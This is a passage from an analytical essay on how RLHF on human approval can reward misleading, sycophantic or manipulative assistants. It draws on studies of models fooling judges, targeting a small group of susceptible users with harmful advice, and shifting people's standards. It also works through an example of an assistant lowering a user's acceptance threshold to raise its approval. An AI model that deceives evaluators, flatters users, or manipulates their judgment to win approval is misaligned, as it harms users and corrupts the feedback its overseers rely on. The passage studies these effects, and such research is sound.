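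RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but judges approved their answers more often and made more mistakes in evaluating them. The last column includes only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on verdicts about such answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
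| Questions, reward model trained on general chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The change in the last column corresponds to about 1 unit in the acceptance formula for questions and 0.8 for programs, and is most likely a rise in b. The answers were wrong both times, so correctness can't explain it. The same judges assessed both versions without knowing which was which, so a general change in their strictness would have affected both. They also spent at least as long on the later version's answers.

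Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how the model became so misleading. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward model never received the passage. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. They did this for only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human judging.

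The judges still approved more wrong answers, but the criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce a model that misleads people this much. A model that can't find out which answer is right can raise its score only by arguing better, so training can't raise q and raises b instead. A real assistant would be in a similar position when a request is beyond its abilities, and users often can't check those answers either.

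Agreeable answers can also win approval without being more accurate. In a user study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. An assistant with no special instructions did not differ significantly from the sycophantic one, so people may already reward ordinary assistants for being agreeable in much the same way.

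### Learning which users to please

A model can also raise its approval rate by treating some users differently from others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on four kinds of conversation, including requests to book tickets and talks with people struggling with harmful habits. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. In each of many rounds, the researchers labeled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the bottom-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on those labels with KTO.

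When every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, the model learned to give them within a few rounds. The researchers then had only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations give good ratings when the model encouraged a harmful habit. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits and to behave properly with the other 98%.

RLHF can favor harmful answers that please only a small group of susceptible users, even if most users would disapprove of them. The best policy in RLHF is separate for each prompt, and the prompt includes what users reveal about themselves. If the model can tell users apart, it can please one group without losing approval from the other. The size of the group matters mainly when the model can't tell them apart. In that case, if a harmful answer gains as much approval from a susceptible user as it loses from anyone else, giving it to everyone raises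 total approval only when more than half of users are susceptible.

Williams and colleagues also tested a case with equal numbers of susceptible and other users, whose opening messages were identical, so the model could tell them apart only as the conversation went on. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. In another version, the only clue was the user's favorite color, and the model learned to use that too.

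This kind of targeting would be hard to see in an average. If acceptance rose from 27% to 73% among 2% of users and stayed the same among the rest, the overall rate would rise by 0.9 percentage points, which a company would probably take for a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also did not distinguish the model trained with 2% susceptible users from the original. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little. Removing conversations that another AI model judged harmful often worked better, but in the booking task it led the model to replace open lies with subtler steering.

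All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. For example, the booking system always failed, and users who took harmful advice had a good experience afterward. The percentages therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are.

The simulated users also couldn't change their standards from one round to the next, because the model that played them stayed the same. Williams and colleagues call the behavior "feedback gaming" because their model exploited weaknesses the simulated users already had. They would reserve "tampering" for a deeper and more lasting change, such as one in a user's values.

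### When people's own verdicts move

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that a trained model could shift the point at which people judge faces to be more sad than happy. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder and half happier, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

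New participants then did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Next, they did it with the classifier, always answering before they saw its answer to the same faces. Their "more sad" answers rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last block, a shift of about half a unit in the acceptance formula. People who instead saw other people's answers showed no significant shift. They also changed their minds after only 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who disagreed with the classifier.

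The classifier exaggerated people's bias because their labels were noisy. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time, which is the best guess if nothing else predicts the label. People are least consistent about borderline answers, so if they are slightly lenient about them, an AI judge trained on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could learn to accept them all. This is mainly a risk if the judge has to give a verdict instead of a probability.

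In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of a set of dots was moving right. An algorithm with a rightward bias made their estimates more biased, and an accurate algorithm made them more accurate. The two effects were equally large by the researchers' measures, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Asking users whether an assistant has changed their standards may therefore be unreliable.

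These experiments come close to showing a model moving a human threshold, but participants were judging whether faces were sad or happy, not whether an AI's work was acceptable. The classifier also wasn't trained to win approval. The faces may have come to look sadder to participants, in which case part of the shift is due to b.

### Weeks with the same assistant

Longer trials are better for testing whether standards change with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an AI model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

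After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen. Cyert and March's averaging rule would predict this if people got used to what they had. The gap shrank about as much as it would if 5% of it closed each session, which is the slower of the two rates in the adapting-judge example. Warmth made no significant difference to how helpful people found the model, and this didn't change significantly over the month.

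The falling ratings could mean that people came to require more warmth, or that they enjoyed the same jokes and confidences less. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations because participants rated only their own version. Either way, Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. Although enjoyment fell, people who had used warm versions for four weeks were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship than people who had used cold ones. A single conversation made no significant difference to this interest a month later.

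*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these trials to measuring people's standards, in this case their standards for each other. It followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those in the AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. People with the agreeable version reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They didn't spend significantly less time with others or feel significantly less understood by them. On average, participants felt less understood by the AI than by other people, but the gap was only 0.13 points for the agreeable version, compared with 0.56 for the neutral one.

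Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that agreeable AI can "raise the bar against which human relationships are judged". Search theory would predict this, because someone with a better alternative should be harder to satisfy. However, the difference in satisfaction is small (0.2 standard deviations), and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Another possible explanation is that talking to an agreeable AI about conflicts turned participants against the people involved. The researchers tested this in a separate study of 1,099 people and found no increase in blame, though they measured it after only one conversation.

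If this interpretation is right, people can come to prefer an assistant without lowering their standard for its answers, because it raises their standard for the alternatives. Even one conversation may slightly affect what people choose. In experiments described in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time.

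Other evidence on repeated use is harder to interpret. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that participants in every experimental group saw their chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions. They may have lowered their standards, or they may have learned what to ask. An assistant can also affect later verdicts by changing what people believe. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in which agreeable answers about personal conflicts made people less willing to repair them. A tenant whose assistant told them they were in the right may reject an honest contract summary a week later. In the acceptance formula, the honest summary's b would have fallen while τ stayed the same.

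If users' standards for AI have changed, they may well have risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people compare an assistant with all the others, so they judge an unchanged model more harshly as its competitors improve. That would be a change in τ, but the model being judged wouldn't have caused it.

To show that training lowers people's threshold for "good enough", researchers would have to train one assistant on real users' approval and another on something else, such as expert checks. They would randomly assign people to use one of the two for a few months, and have everyone rate the same unlabeled answers, written by neither assistant, before and after. If users of the first assistant became more willing to accept both sound and flawed answers, a lower threshold would be a likely explanation. If they became more willing to accept only the flawed ones,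 they would have become worse at spotting errors. The study would be expensive, and Williams and colleagues note that repeatedly deploying models like theirs to real people could also be unethical.

### How lowering the threshold can pay

Nobody seems to have observed this effect, but there are theoretical reasons to expect it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person by a state, θ, that determines how they would score any action by an AI system. The state covers preferences, beliefs and moods, and the system's actions can change it. The same action can then have several scores, depending on the person's state. For accept-or-reject judgments, the simplest version of θ is the threshold τ.

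Suppose a user with a threshold of 1 asks for two contract summaries. If the assistant puts all its effort into both, each has a quality of 1.5 and a 62% chance of a thumbs-up. Suppose it instead spends part of the first answer explaining that contract summaries are never very good, and this lowers the user's threshold to 0 before the second request. The first answer then has a quality of 1 and a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, while the second has the usual quality of 1.5 and an 82% chance. The user gives 1.32 thumbs-up on average instead of 1.24, even though the first summary was worse and the second no better.

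Which plan comes out ahead depends on which threshold does the judging:

| Threshold used to judge both answers | Full effort both times | Lower the threshold first |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current one at each step | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| The user's initial one | 1.24 | 1.12 |
| The user's final one | 1.24 | 1.55 |

With only two requests and the current threshold used for judging, the explanation has to lower the threshold by at least 0.57 to be worth giving. With ten requests, a lasting drop of 0.06 is enough. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally, for a simple class of cases, that a system that plans far enough ahead will cause a change in the person if the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it.

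In one example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would score the first step −100, but after that he would score each step +100. The total is positive from the third step on, so the system should influence him if it counts his reaction at the time of each step.

### Whose standard should count

Judging a system by the person's current standard rewards it for changing how they will feel later, though this approach seems to respect how they feel at each moment. Carroll and colleagues compare this with recommendation systems that maximize clicks over time. Judging by the person's final standard is even more permissive, because a changed person can approve in retrospect of how the system changed them. Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF with this second case, since people rate an answer after reading it, when anything in it that softens their judgment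 has already affected them.

Judging an assistant by a person's initial standard removes the incentive in the contract example, but it can mean relying on views the person has outgrown. For example, a tenant might at first want only a reassuring summary and later learn to check the notice period. An assistant still judged by the first standard would keep reassuring them. Serving the initial standard can also change people in ways they come to regret. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that served his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

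Developers make the same kind of choice when they decide whether to give less weight to old labels, which reflect an earlier standard.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight options. One is to use the standard the person would have developed without the AI system, but then the system can't help people improve on that standard. Another accepts a system only if it is better than doing nothing by every standard the person might come to hold. That rule is safe, but it sometimes leaves doing nothing as the only choice. They conclude that every option either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

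### Welcome influence and short horizons

An assistant can lower someone's threshold without manipulating them. If a tenant expects one page to cover every clause in a long contract, an honest explanation of why it can't should lower their threshold. Carroll and colleagues point out that two stories can have the same mathematical structure even though the influence seems sinister in one and desirable in the other. We therefore can't tell from the fall in τ alone whether the assistant did anything wrong.

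People can also learn better standards from AI. In Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment, working with the accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Students and therapy patients often want their tutor or therapist to change how they judge things, so a rule against any influence on users' judgment would exclude some of the most useful assistants.

But training on approval may discourage this kind of teaching. If the first answer in the contract example taught the user to look for missing clauses, and so raised their threshold to 2, the second summary's chance of a thumbs-up would fall from 62% to 38%. A system trained on both ratings would learn to avoid teaching such things, unless doing so also helped users recognize good summaries.

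Another reply is that most training doesn't count rewards far enough ahead for the two-step plan to work. The number of steps whose rewards count is called the *horizon*. With a horizon of one request, the assistant in the example does better with full effort, which has a 62% chance of approval instead of 50%. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with horizons of one or two. They attributed this to unstable training, so better methods might give a different result.

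A short horizon doesn't help if a remark in an answer lowers the judge's threshold for that same answer. It can also hide the later harm from influence. Carroll and colleagues use the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system that counts only today's clicks will choose clickbait, which a system that plans further ahead would avoid. The warm versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a similar early advantage, most of which disappeared within a month.

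Rewarding long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI planned to do after the GPT-4o update, would therefore penalize flattery that users tire of. But it would also give a lasting drop in users' standards more time to raise the model's reward.
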